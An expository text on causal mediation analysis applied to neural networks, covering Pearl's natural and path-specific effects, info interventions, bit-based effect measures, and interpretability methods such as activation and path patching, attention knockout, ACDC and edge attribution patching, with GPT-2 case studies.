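Pearl shows that the total effect of going from 0 to 1 always equals the natural direct effect of that change minus the natural indirect effect of going back from 1 to 0. In the multiplication example, the indirect effect of going back is the change in $Y$ when $M$ goes from 1 to 0 while $X$ stays at 1. $Y$ falls from 1 to 0, so this effect is $-1$. The direct effect is 0, so the total effect is $0 - (-1) = 1$.

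The direction of a replacement therefore matters in a network. If we copy the new value of $M$ into the original run, $Y$ stays at 0 and $M$ appears to have no role. If we copy the old value of $M$ into the changed run, $Y$ drops from 1 to 0 and $M$ appears to account for the whole effect.

### Sending different values along different edges

A natural indirect effect includes every route through the mediator. To find the effect along one route, Pearl proposes sending the changed value along some edges of the causal graph and the old value along the others. Suppose that

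$$Z = X, \qquad V = X + 3Z, \qquad Y = Z + 2V.$$

When $X$ changes from 0 to 1, $Y$ rises from 0 to 9. To find how much of this rise comes through $X \to Z \to V \to Y$, we first run the model with $X = 0$ and record the value of each variable, which is always 0. We then compute $Z$ from the new $X$, which gives 1, and $V$ from the new $Z$ and the old $X$, which gives 3. Finally, we compute $Y$ from the new $V$ and the old $Z$, which gives 6. The same procedure gives 2 for $X \to V \to Y$ and 1 for $X \to Z \to Y$, and the three effects add up to 9 because the model is linear. Holding $Z$ or $V$ constant would not isolate the first path, because both have to change along it.

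In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) call edges that carry old values "blocked". The natural direct effect is the path-specific effect when only the edge from $X$ to $Y$ is open, and the natural indirect effect is the path-specific effect when only that edge is blocked.

Their example is the AIDS drug AZT, which can cause pneumonia and headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. In the model, the drug, the pneumonia, the antibiotics and the painkillers all affect survival directly, but headaches affect it only through the painkillers. To study how antibiotics interact with AZT, a researcher might ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Answering this means blocking the edge from antibiotics to survival and leaving the other edges open.

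### What experiments on people cannot determine

The quantity $Y_{1,M_0}$ is a patient's outcome under treatment with the mediator kept at its untreated level. We could learn that level only by leaving the same patient untreated, so the quantity combines two situations that never occur together in one person. Two randomised groups do not provide it. Robins and Greenland showed that even a randomised crossover trial, in which each person goes through both conditions, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions, because it records $Y_0$ and $Y_1$ but not $Y_{1,M_0}$.

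Pearl proposes an assumption that would fill the gap. Suppose that, once we take certain background variables into account, a person's $M_0$ says nothing further about how $Y$ would respond to settings of $X$ and $M$. In the simplest case, with no background variables to consider, the average natural direct effect is

$$\sum_m \big(E[Y_{1,m}] - E[Y_{0,m}]\big)\, P(M_0 = m).$$

Under certain cross-world assumptions, the natural direct effect is an average of controlled direct effects, weighted by how often each value of the mediator occurs without treatment. These assumptions relate what happens to a person under one treatment to what would happen to that person under another. Naimi (2014) reviews the dispute over them.

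Some path-specific effects remain out of reach even if the random influences on different variables are independent and we can randomise every variable. Let $U$ be a fair coin toss that differs from person to person, and compare two designs:

$$R = U \qquad \text{or} \qquad R = U \oplus X.$$

In both designs, $V$ copies $R$ and $Y = R \oplus V$. Whatever value we give $X$, $R$ is 1 in half of all people, so every randomised experiment has the same results in both designs. If we change $X$ from 0 to 1 but block the edge from $V$ to $Y$, $Y$ receives the new value of $R$ directly and the old value through $V$. In the first design the two values are equal, so $Y$ stays at 0 and the path-specific effect is zero. In the second they always differ, so $Y$ becomes 1 and the effect is 1.

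Avin and colleagues prove that, when the random influences are independent, experiments fail to determine a path-specific effect exactly when this pattern is present. In the pattern, the changed cause reaches some variable by an open path, and that variable leads to the outcome by both an open path and a blocked one. Pneumonia is such a variable in the AZT example, since it affects survival both directly and through antibiotics. Blocking the path through painkillers instead causes no problem, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

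Researchers call a variable like $R$ a recanting witness, because the outcome receives two contradictory values of it. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops a theory of mediation that avoids nested counterfactuals and makes its claims testable in future randomised trials. It finds that the theory remains closely linked to the nested definitions unless there is a recanting witness.

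### Why a network can be run both ways

None of these obstacles applies to a network that researchers can run repeatedly on the same input. To obtain $Y_{1,M_0}$, they run it with $X = 0$, store the mediator's activation, then run it with $X = 1$ and overwrite the mediator with the stored value. They can handle a recanting witness by storing two values of the same component and sending each along a different path. In the example with $R$, running the network at both settings of $X$ with the same $U$ would show which design it has.

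We can therefore compute the effects for each prompt without cross-world assumptions, then average them. We still have to choose which two prompts to compare and which components to count as mediators.

### Changing the value that a receiver gets

An ordinary intervention replaces the function that computes the sender's value. *Info Intervention* (Gong and Zhu, 2019) proposes keeping that function and replacing only what the receivers get from the sender. In its motivating example, it is unclear what setting a person's age to 32 would mean, but a company could be told that an applicant is 32 while the applicant's real age stays the same.

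Let $Z$ influence both a treatment $T$ and an outcome $Y$, and let $\epsilon$ represent other influences on $T$. The two interventions change the model as follows.

| Model | Treatment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | $T = f_T(Z, \epsilon)$ | $Y = f_Y(T, Z)$ |
| $do(T = t)$ | $T = t$ | $Y = f_Y(t, Z)$ |
| Info intervention, $\sigma(T = t)$ | $T = f_T(Z, \epsilon)$ | $Y = f_Y(t, Z)$ |

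The last two rows have the same outcome. Gong and Zhu prove the general result that the two interventions give the same distribution for every variable except the sender. They describe causation in this framework as information transfer, but "information" here means the value supplied to a receiver, not a number of bits. The main difference is that the basic version keeps the sender's real value in the model, where it can be compared with the value its receivers got.

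The generalised info intervention can send a separate value along each edge. A "precision" info intervention changes the value for only some of the receivers. Other variants add a constant to the sender's value, or apply a function to it, before it reaches the receivers.

With $X$, $M$ and $Y$ as before and $X = 0$ as the baseline, sending 1 to both $M$ and $Y$ gives the total effect. Sending 1 only to $Y$ gives the natural direct effect, and sending 1 only to $M$ gives the natural indirect effect. At the end of his paper, Pearl similarly suggests that selecting a mechanism's inputs is more fundamental to causation than assigning values to its outputs. Janzing and colleagues' cut wire also changes one receiver's input without changing the sender, but the new input is random.

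### Natural effects measured in bits

Ay and Polani's information flow has no equivalent of the natural effects, because it sets the mediator to a value instead of letting the mediator respond to one value of $X$ while $Y$ receives another. Schamberg, Xie and colleagues (2020) provide such an equivalent in *Direct and Indirect Effects – An Information Theoretic Perspective*.

They also explain why causal strength cannot replace it. A contraceptive pill may raise the risk of thrombosis directly and lower it by preventing pregnancy, which is itself a risk. If the two effects cancel exactly, the total effect should be zero. But causal strength must be positive for a set of arrows whenever it is positive for some of them, so it would not be zero here.

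Schamberg and colleagues measure the effect of one value $x$, where information flow averages over all values of $X$. They compare the distribution of $Y$ after setting $X = x$ with the distribution it would have if some or all of the influence of $X$ came from a random value $x'$, drawn from the usual distribution of $X$. With $D$ for relative entropy, their specific natural direct and indirect effects are

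$$\text{SNDE}(x) = D\Big(p(Y \mid do(x)) \,\Big\|\, \sum_{x',m} p(x')\, p(m \mid do(x))\, p(Y \mid do(x', m))\Big),$$

$$\text{SNIE}(x) = D\Big(p(Y \mid do(x)) \,\Big\|\, \sum_{x',m} p(x')\, p(m \mid do(x'))\, p(Y \mid do(x, m))\Big).$$

For the direct effect, $Y$ receives the random value directly while $M$ responds to $x$. For the indirect effect, $M$ responds to the random value while $Y$ receives $x$ directly. For the specific total effect, both receive the random value.

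The formulas give different answers for the two values of $X$ when $X$ is a fair bit, $M = X$ and $Y = XM$.

| Effect in bits | Setting $X = 0$ | Setting $X = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Specific total | 1 | 1 |
| Specific natural direct | 0 | 1 |
| Specific natural indirect | 0 | 1 |

$Y$ is 1 only if both inputs are 1, so randomising either one when $X = 1$ makes $Y$ unpredictable. When $X = 0$, randomising one input leaves $Y$ at 0 because the other input is still 0. The first column agrees with Pearl's natural effects, which also start from $X = 0$ and change one route at a time. As with his effects, the direct and indirect parts need not add up to the total.

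Averaging the specific total effect over the usual distribution of $X$ gives Ay and Polani's flow. Schamberg and colleagues also show that causal strength and flow with the mediator imposed are averages of the same specific controlled effect with different weights, as in Ay and Polani's last diamond.

Specific effects are useful when a cause is rarely active. Schamberg and colleagues give the example of a lottery, which has a negligible average effect on spending but a large effect on the winners. The sender in the earlier example is 1 on one input in a hundred, and its average effect was 0.081 bits. Its specific total effect is 6.64 bits when it is 1 and 0.014 bits when it is 0.

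A gate shows a similar contrast. Suppose $Y$ copies a fair bit $X$ with a 10 per cent error rate, except that one time in ten a second variable, $G$, turns $Y$ into a coin toss. On average, the causal strength of $G$ is about 0.06 bits and that of $X$ is 0.48 bits. In the cases where $G$ acts, $G$ has a specific effect of about half a bit and $X$ has none.

Schamberg and colleagues tested the measures on 9,840 two-week periods of simulated climate data. They found that the effect of El Niño, a warm phase of the Pacific Ocean, on temperatures in the north-western United States was about three times the average over all phases.

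The specific effects are still measured in bits, and they can be infinite in a network without internal noise. Schamberg and colleagues describe a chain in which each unit passes on a bit and occasionally flips it. If we force the middle unit to disagree with the first, its specific effect on the last grows without limit as flips become rarer, because the forced outcome would otherwise almost never happen.

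### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues applied Pearl's definitions to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). They studied five versions of GPT-2, with 82 million to 1.6 billion parameters, and treated neurons and attention heads as mediators between the prompt and the next word.

Given the prompt "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of about 0.14. When the researchers replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 31.5/2.4, or about 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, $13.1/0.14 - 1 \approx 92.6$. For the natural direct effect, they changed the word to "man" but kept a chosen neuron at its value for "nurse". For the natural indirect effect, they kept "nurse" and gave the neuron its value for "man".

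They repeated this with 2,873 prompts, made by combining 17 sentence templates with 169 professions. The average total effect was 112 in the small version of GPT-2 and 225 in the largest. It was 0.12 in a small version with random weights, so the bias came from training.

To study attention, they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", with "was caring" and "was screaming" as possible continuations. They changed "she" to "he" and intervened on each head's attention weights. In the small model, changing 10 of the 144 heads was enough to match the effect of changing all of them. In the experiment on professions, changing about 4 per cent of neurons was enough. Many of the remaining heads and neurons reduced the effect, which is partly why a small group could match the whole network.

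The sum of the separate heads' effects differed from the effect of changing all heads together by only 0.7 to 11.3 per cent. The total effect was also close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which Vig and colleagues had not expected in such a nonlinear model. The heads' attention and the other routes therefore interacted little on these sentences.

For neurons in the small model, by contrast, the separate indirect effects added up to 4.0, while changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons amplify one another's effects. But some of the gap may come from measuring effects as ratios. If two neurons each triple the ratio, and changing both multiplies it by 9, their separate effects of 2 add up to 4, while their joint effect is 8. Vig and colleagues report that their results were robust to the choice of metric.

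Tests on two other models that predict the next word gave similar results for attention. Results were mixed for models such as BERT, which fill in missing words, possibly because there is no single obvious way to score their answers.

These indirect effects measure the prompt's influence on the prediction through a component, but they include every route from that component to the prediction. A neuron with a large indirect effect might act on the output directly or through later heads. Vig and colleagues suggest using path-specific effects to separate these routes. The next section covers path patching, which computes these effects in transformers.

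## Changing the message on a single connection in a transformer

Vig and colleagues measured how much of a prompt's influence on the next word passed through each attention head, but not where it went after leaving the head. To follow it further, we have to change what one receiver gets from the head without changing what the head sends to anything else. The running example needs a third component to show the difference. This time $W$ is 0 or 1, and

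$$A = W, \qquad C = A, \qquad B = 0.2A + 0.3C + 0.5W.$$

$B$ receives the input, $A$'s copy of the input, and $C$'s copy of $A$. Suppose $W = 1$ in the original prompt and $W = 0$ in an altered one. $B$ then falls from 1 to 0, and we want to know how much of this fall comes through each connection.

### Activation patching

Activation patching changes the sender and lets everything after it respond:

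1. Run the network on the altered prompt and store the sender's activation.
2. Run it on the original prompt and record the receiver or the prediction.
3. Run the original prompt again, overwrite the sender's activation with the stored value, and recompute everything that follows.
4. Compare the results of the last two runs.

In the example, we overwrite $A$ with 0 while $W$ stays at 1. $C$ copies the new value of $A$, so $B = 0 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.5$, a change of $-0.5$. This change is both the total effect of $A$ on $B$ and the natural indirect effect of the prompt on $B$ through $A$. The remaining $-0.5$ comes from the shared input and appears only when $W$ itself changes.

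Patching $C$ instead of $A$ changes $B$ by $-0.3$. We can't add this to the effect of patching $A$, which already includes the effect through $C$.

### Path patching

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to separate such routes. It takes five steps:

1. Run the network on the original prompt and on the altered prompt, and store the activations from both.
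2. Begin another run on the original prompt, and replace the sender's output with its value from the altered prompt.
3. In the same run, freeze the components between the sender and the receiver by overwriting their outputs with the stored values from the original prompt.
4. Record what the receiver would get.
5. Run the original prompt once more, changing only what the receiver gets to the recorded value, and recompute everything after it.

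For the connection from $A$ to $B$, we set $A$ to 0 and freeze $C$ at 1. $B$ is then $0 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8$, so the connection accounts for $-0.2$. The fifth step matters when the receiver is an intermediate component, such as the query, key or value of a later head, and we want to know how the change affects the prediction.

The table gives the quantity that each variant estimates.

| Change to the original run | Treatment of $C$ | Quantity | Change in $B$ |
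|---|---|---|---|
| Patch $A$ | Responds | Total effect of $A$ | $-0.5$ |
| Patch only $A \to B$ | Frozen at its original value | Natural direct effect of $A$ | $-0.2$ |
| Patch only $A \to B$ | Set to a chosen value, such as an average | Controlled direct effect of $A$ | $-0.2$ |
| Patch only $A \to C$ | Responds, while $B$ still reads the original $A$ | Path-specific effect of $A \to C \to B$ | $-0.3$ |

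The natural and controlled direct effects are equal here because $B$ is a weighted sum, with no interaction between its inputs.

A "direct" effect also depends on which components we freeze. Wang and colleagues froze only the other attention heads. They recomputed the MLPs (the small networks that work on one position at a time) and the layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream. If $C$ were an MLP, they would recompute it, and the direct effect of $A$ would be $-0.5$. This is a reasonable choice for tracing communication between token positions, because only attention heads move information from one position to another. But a "direct" connection between two heads may then include a lot of computation.

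### Copying from the altered run or into it

Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, by restoring a component's original value in a run on the altered prompt. They call this denoising and the procedure described above noising. In the running example, both procedures give an effect of 0.5 for $A$. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that in general the two effects differ by the interaction term from the previous section. They call the result of noising the "natural indirect effect" and the result of denoising the "pure indirect effect". In Pearl's terms, both are natural indirect effects, for changes of the prompt in opposite directions.

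In a transformer, the interaction is between a component and its bypass, the earlier information that the residual stream carries past it. If $\delta_A$ is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, $\delta_R$ the change in the bypass, and $\kappa$ the greatest curvature of the later computation over the values involved, then

$$|\text{interaction}| \le \|\delta_A\|\,\|\delta_R\|\,\kappa.$$

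The interaction is zero when the later computation is linear, like the weighted sum in the example. It is small when the prompts differ very little. Vaidvanathan and colleagues suggest this is why Vig and colleagues found so little interaction for attention heads when they changed only "she" to "he".

With less similar prompts, the direction of patching can change which heads seem important. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads of GPT-2 small by each method. The rank correlation was 0.996 on a subject-verb agreement task where the altered prompt changed one word between singular and plural. On a task that involves two names in a sentence, it was 0.919 when the altered prompt swapped the names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation for the same task with unrelated names was 0.15.

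### How GPT-2 small finds the indirect object

The task with the names comes from Wang and colleagues, who developed path patching to study it. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. One way to do this is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. It gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated name. The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 prompts, and the correct name scored higher in 99.3 per cent of them. To make the altered prompts, they replaced the names in each sentence with three different random ones, so that no name occurred twice.

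They worked backwards from the prediction. First they patched the connection from each head to the final logits, averaging over more than 200 pairs of prompts. They then treated the heads that mattered most as receivers and looked for earlier heads that affected them. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero. The last column gives the logit difference that remained when they removed the group in question along with every head they had not identified. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average over prompts with three different names.

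| Group | Heads | Connection patched | Logit difference without the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | To the final logits | 2.11 |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | To the final logits | 4.07 |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | To the queries of the Name Movers | 0.24 |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | To the values or keys of the S-Inhibition heads | 0.60 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | To the values or keys of the S-Inhibition heads | 0.97 |
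| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | To the keys of the Induction heads | 1.31 |

At the second "John", the Duplicate Token heads attend to the first "John". The Induction heads attend to "went", the word after the first "John", where the Previous Token heads have written information about the name before it. Both groups write a signal to the residual stream at the second "John" that marks the name as a repeat. The S-Inhibition heads then move this signal to the last word of the prompt, where it changes the queries of the Name Movers so that they attend less to "John" and more to "Mary".

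The Name Movers gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.59. Wang and colleagues also applied these heads' weights to single names and computed logits directly from the outputs. The input name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. When the researchers patched the connections from all four S-Inhibition heads to the Name Movers' queries, attention to the first "John" increased.

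Negative Name Movers lower the logit of the name they attend to, so removing them raises the logit difference. Removing the Name Movers has a modest effect because eight backup heads (discussed in a later section) take over. Including these backups, the circuit (the set of components responsible for the task) contains 26 heads.

Keeping these heads and removing all the others preserved 87 per cent of the original logit difference. This is good evidence that the circuit can do most of the task, but not that it does the task the same way as the full model. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found some that produced a gap of up to 3.09 between the two. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that replacing the outputs of all 144 heads with those from prompts with three names reduced the logit difference by 3.68,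 less than the 4.7 from replacing only the 26 in the circuit. The effects of separate heads therefore can't just be added up.

The account of the circuit also led to the prediction that, if the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating the correct name should confuse it. When Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" into the prompts, the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4 per cent of them, up from 0.7 per cent. When the inserted sentence mentioned the other name instead, the model preferred the wrong name in 0.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

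Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, used path patching to reproduce the circuit in GPT-2 medium. They then applied the same method to a task in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and gives the colour of one. The two tasks shared 25 of their 32 most important heads. The S-Inhibition heads were active in the second task but did not help, because they spread their signal over several colours. When Merullo and colleagues made four middle-layer heads behave as they do in the task with names, accuracy rose from 49.6 to 93.7 per cent. The later heads responded as expected from the original circuit, which is stronger evidence of a working connection than the overlap in heads.

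### Telling the sender of a signal from a relay

The large effect of patching the S-Inhibition heads does not by itself show that they detect the repeated name. In the running example, patching $C$ changes $B$ by $-0.3$ even though $C$ only copies $A$.

To find out where $C$ gets its signal, we can patch only the connection from $A$ to $C$. This also changes $B$ by $-0.3$, so everything $C$ contributes comes from $A$. Suppose instead that $C$ relayed half of its signal from $A$ and read the other half, $W$, from the shared input. Patching $C$ with its value from the altered prompt would still change $B$ by $-0.3$, but patching the connection from $A$ would change it by only $-0.15$.

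Wang and colleagues used a similar comparison for the repeated name and found that the S-Inhibition heads mainly pass on the position of its first occurrence, and to a lesser extent the name itself. When they patched in these heads' outputs from prompts with the two opening names swapped, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to $-0.99$, so the model now preferred the wrong name. The S-Inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John" and not directly to the first, so an earlier head must have written the first one's position there.

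Patching connections to the S-Inhibition heads' values identified the Duplicate Token and Induction heads as the likely source. Wang and colleagues then replaced the outputs of these two groups with their outputs on prompts where the names' positions were altered. The logit difference fell by at least 88 per cent of the amount it fell when they patched the S-Inhibition heads. When they used prompts with different names in the same positions, the fall was less than 8 per cent as large. The Duplicate Token and Induction heads therefore send the position signal, and the S-Inhibition heads carry it to the end of the prompt.

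This conclusion needs both experiments. The 88 per cent figure comes from activation patching, which includes every route from the earlier heads to the prediction, even those that bypass the S-Inhibition heads. The path patching experiment shows that this connection matters, but its altered prompts both changed the names and removed the repetition, so it does not show which part of the signal matters. Wang and colleagues also did not work out how the Induction heads' output comes to indicate a position.

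The direction of patching matters here too, because a researcher who used only denoising could miss the heads that send the signal. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that Duplicate Token and Previous Token heads had almost no effect under denoising. Restoring one of these heads in a run with three different names is not enough, because its signal depends on other heads that are still in the state produced by the altered prompt.

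### Testing a whole set of paths

Wang and colleagues patched one connection or group of connections at a time. In *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) extended the method to any set of paths from the input to the output. They change all the paths that should be unimportant and check that the output stays the same, whereas the usual test is to change a path that seems important and look for an effect.

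To give each path its own input, they redraw the network as a tree. Whenever several components read the same output, each reader gets a separate copy of the component that produced it, along with everything before it. The running example has three paths, so the tree has three copies of $W$:

$$B = 0.2\,W_{A \to B} + 0.3\,W_{A \to C \to B} + 0.5\,W_{\text{direct}}.$$

The copies on important paths receive the original prompt, and all the others receive the same altered prompt. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that the result is exactly Pearl's path-specific effect for a network without randomness.

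They call the average size of the resulting change in the output the unexplained effect. Dividing it by the average effect of altering the whole prompt gives the share that a hypothesis leaves unexplained:

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{unexplained effect}}{\text{total effect}}.$$

Suppose we claim that only the direct link from $W$ to $B$ matters. We set $W_{\text{direct}}$ to 1 and the other two copies of $W$ to 0. This gives $B = 0.5$ instead of 1, so the hypothesis explains 50 per cent. If we add the path through $C$, $B$ is 0.8 and the hypothesis explains 80 per cent.

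Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this measure to test the standard account of induction heads. If "Nathan" appeared earlier in a text, these heads help a model continue a second "N" with "athan". In the simplest account, a previous-token head in an early layer marks "athan" as following "N". At the second "N", an induction head in a later layer attends to the token with this mark and copies it.

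They examined a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs, which contained two induction heads. A score of zero meant that a hypothesis did no better than ignoring these two heads altogether. They revised the account three times:

| Paths included in the hypothesis | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| Keys depend only on the previous-token head, and queries and values read their own token directly | 28.2% |
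| Also allow each token to reach the induction heads through any first-layer head at a relevant position | 48.6% |
| Also allow the match to use up to three recent tokens | 55.2% |
| Also allow one induction head to read the earlier tokens it may copy without a match | 73.5% |

They made the last change after looking at individual tokens that the hypothesis did not explain. The model had predicted repeated words such as "Newport" better than it could by induction alone. One of the two heads also seemed to do what they call parroting, which raises the probability of tokens that have already appeared and tend to recur, regardless of what came before them. The simplest account was correct about the main connections but left out most of what the two heads did on ordinary text.

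A high score means that the chosen paths are sufficient, but other paths may carry the same information. If the output is a majority vote among identical components, any majority of them scores 100 per cent, and the rest appear unimportant. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also warn that effects in opposite directions can cancel if researchers average the model's performance before comparing it, so their measure takes the size of the change for each input before averaging. Choosing the paths by hand is slow, and the next section covers methods that automate the search.

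### Blocking attention between positions

Attention knockout blocks communication between two positions instead of changing what passes between them, so unlike path patching, it does not need an altered prompt that matches the original token by token. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used it in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* to study prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should continue with "Apple".

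The researcher sets a head's query-key comparison for the chosen pair of positions to minus infinity before the head turns its comparisons into attention weights, which makes the weight for that pair zero. Geva and colleagues did this for every head in a layer, so the later position could not read anything from the earlier one in that layer. But information may already have travelled between the positions in an earlier layer, or through a third position. To reduce this leakage, they blocked the connection in several consecutive layers at once, nine in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL and five in the 28-layer GPT-J.

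Geva and colleagues tested each model on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly. Blocking the last position from reading the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the correct answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking it from reading the rest of the prompt, which expresses the relation ("is owned by"), reduced the probability by 35 to 45 per cent, with the largest effect in earlier layers. They conclude that information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject.

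They also checked whether the attention heads' combined output at the last position already favoured the final answer. In GPT-2 XL, this output favoured the answer in at least one layer for 68.2 per cent of prompts, and for 30.2 per cent when they blocked the subject. The attention step therefore delivers something close to the answer in many cases.

Merullo and colleagues used the same kind of block in the coloured-objects task. When the last position could not read the words of the question, accuracy fell from 49.6 to 35 per cent, about the same as choosing randomly among the three colours.

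Knockout measures the effect of losing a link between positions but does not identify which head or message is responsible. It also raises the other attention weights, because the weights must still add up to one. If a head gives weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to three positions and we block the first, the other two weights become about 0.67 and 0.33. The position receiving the information then gets more from the other two, so some of the effect may come from this extra input instead of the missing message.

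### Cutting an edge and removing a subspace

A component can hold information that the rest of the network doesn't use. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) tested this in a task where they knew what the network had to retrieve. They trained transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer on sequences of nested brackets such as "([{}])". To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched, which they call the top of the stack.

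The researchers trained simple models, called probes, to predict other properties of the sequence from the residual stream. One was depth, the number of brackets still open, and another was the distance between two brackets in the tree that describes the nesting. On new sequences, the probes' predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth and 0.35 with the true distance.

Sharma and colleagues then compared two interventions. In one, they removed the subspace of the residual stream that the distance probe used. In the other, they used attention knockout in the second layer to cut the link from the current position to the top of the stack. They measured accuracy on bracket pairs at least 10 positions apart, which was close to 100 per cent before any intervention.

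| Intervention | Change in accuracy | Change in the control | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 2 distance directions | 0.000 | −0.197 | 2 random directions |
| Remove 4 distance directions | −0.006 | −0.301 | 4 random directions |
| Remove 8 distance directions | −0.015 | −0.485 | 8 random directions |
| Remove 32 distance directions | −0.458 | −0.751 | 32 random directions |
| Cut the link to the top of the stack | −0.967 | −0.014 | A random link |

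The results for the link are from harder versions of the task, with up to 40 types of bracket. In these versions, removing the depth directions had no effect, but cutting one link destroyed almost all of the model's ability to match distant brackets.

The model may still use depth or distance. When Sharma and colleagues removed the corresponding directions from the second layer's queries and keys instead, the attention weight on the top of the stack fell by 0.78 to 0.89. The timing of the interventions may explain the difference. The probes read the stream after the final layer, when the attention head has already retrieved the bracket. If the researchers also removed the directions there, it was too late to affect the retrieval. It is safer to conclude that the final prediction doesn't need these directions, although the attention step may.

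Activation patching gave results consistent with those from cutting the link. Sharma and colleagues changed the type of an opening bracket, which made the model predict the wrong closing bracket, and then restored the original residual stream at the closing position. Restoring it before the second layer's attention corrected none of the errors, while restoring it afterwards corrected all of them. The full correction was inevitable, because after the last attention step only the activations at that position affect the prediction. The failure before that step is more informative, because it shows that the bracket's type had not yet reached the closing position.

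One network trained from different random starting weights did the retrieval in its first layer instead. Networks also differed in a second task, where a verb had to agree with a subject earlier in the sentence. In three of four networks, cutting the link between subject and verb in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth also used the first layer, and only cutting the link in both layers made its accuracy collapse. A researcher who tested only the second layer of that network would have underestimated how much the verb's position depended on the subject.

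## Estimating thousands of connections at once

Path patching and attention knockout test connections that a researcher has already chosen. To search a whole network this way, we would have to run the network separately for every pair of sender and receiver. GPT-2 small has 157 possible senders: the token embeddings, 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs. It has 445 possible receivers if we count each head's query, key and value separately and add the MLPs and the final logits. A receiver reads only from components that come before it, which leaves 32,491 connections, or edges. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) states that exact scores require two runs per edge for each prompt. At that rate, 100 prompts would take about 6.5 million runs.

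### Removing edges one at a time

Arthur Conmy and colleagues introduced Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC) in 2023 to automate the backwards search that Wang and colleagues had done by hand. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, describe it as a pruning search that starts at the output:

1. Take a receiver, beginning with the final logits.
2. Replace one of its incoming messages with the value from the altered prompt, and measure the change in the output.
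3. If the change is below a threshold, leave the replacement in place for the rest of the search. Otherwise, restore the original message.
4. Continue with the receiver's other edges, then move to an earlier receiver.

The search is greedy, meaning that it never reconsiders an edge it has removed. Suppose $Y$ is 1 if $X_1$ or $X_2$ is 1 and 0 otherwise, and that both inputs are 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one. Replacing $X_1$ alone leaves $Y$ at 1, so ACDC removes the edge from $X_1$. Replacing $X_2$ as well changes $Y$ to 0, so ACDC keeps the edge from $X_2$. In the opposite order, it would keep the edge from $X_1$ and remove the one from $X_2$. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that changing only the order in which ACDC visited the heads within each layer produced substantially different circuits.

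ACDC still needs at least one run per edge, so it remains slow for large models.

### One gradient in place of many runs

Attribution patching replaces most of these runs with a gradient, the rate at which the output changes as an activation changes. A backward pass, which training uses to adjust weights, computes the gradients for all activations together and takes about as much computation as two forward passes. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda estimates that patching every head at every position in GPT-2 XL would take 120,000 forward passes for a 100-token prompt, while attribution patching would take about as much computation as four.

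Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, apply the idea to edges and call the result edge attribution patching (EAP). Let $u$ be the sender's output and $v$ the receiver's input on the original prompt, and let $u'$ be the sender's output on the altered prompt. The receiver reads the residual stream, which is a sum, so replacing this one message changes the receiver's input from $v$ to $v + (u' - u)$. If $L$ is the metric, such as the logit difference, a linear approximation gives

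$$L(v + u' - u) - L(v) \approx (u' - u)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial v}.$$

The difference $u' - u$ depends only on the sender, and the gradient depends only on the receiver. One forward pass on each prompt gives all the differences, and one backward pass on the original prompt gives all the gradients. In GPT-2 small, the differences for 157 senders and the gradients for 445 receivers are enough to calculate all 32,491 scores. EAP averages each edge's score over many pairs of prompts and keeps the edges whose averages are largest in absolute value.

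The gradient accounts for every path from the receiver to the output, as in the last step of path patching. The estimate treats all components between the sender and the receiver as frozen, including the MLPs that Wang and colleagues recomputed.

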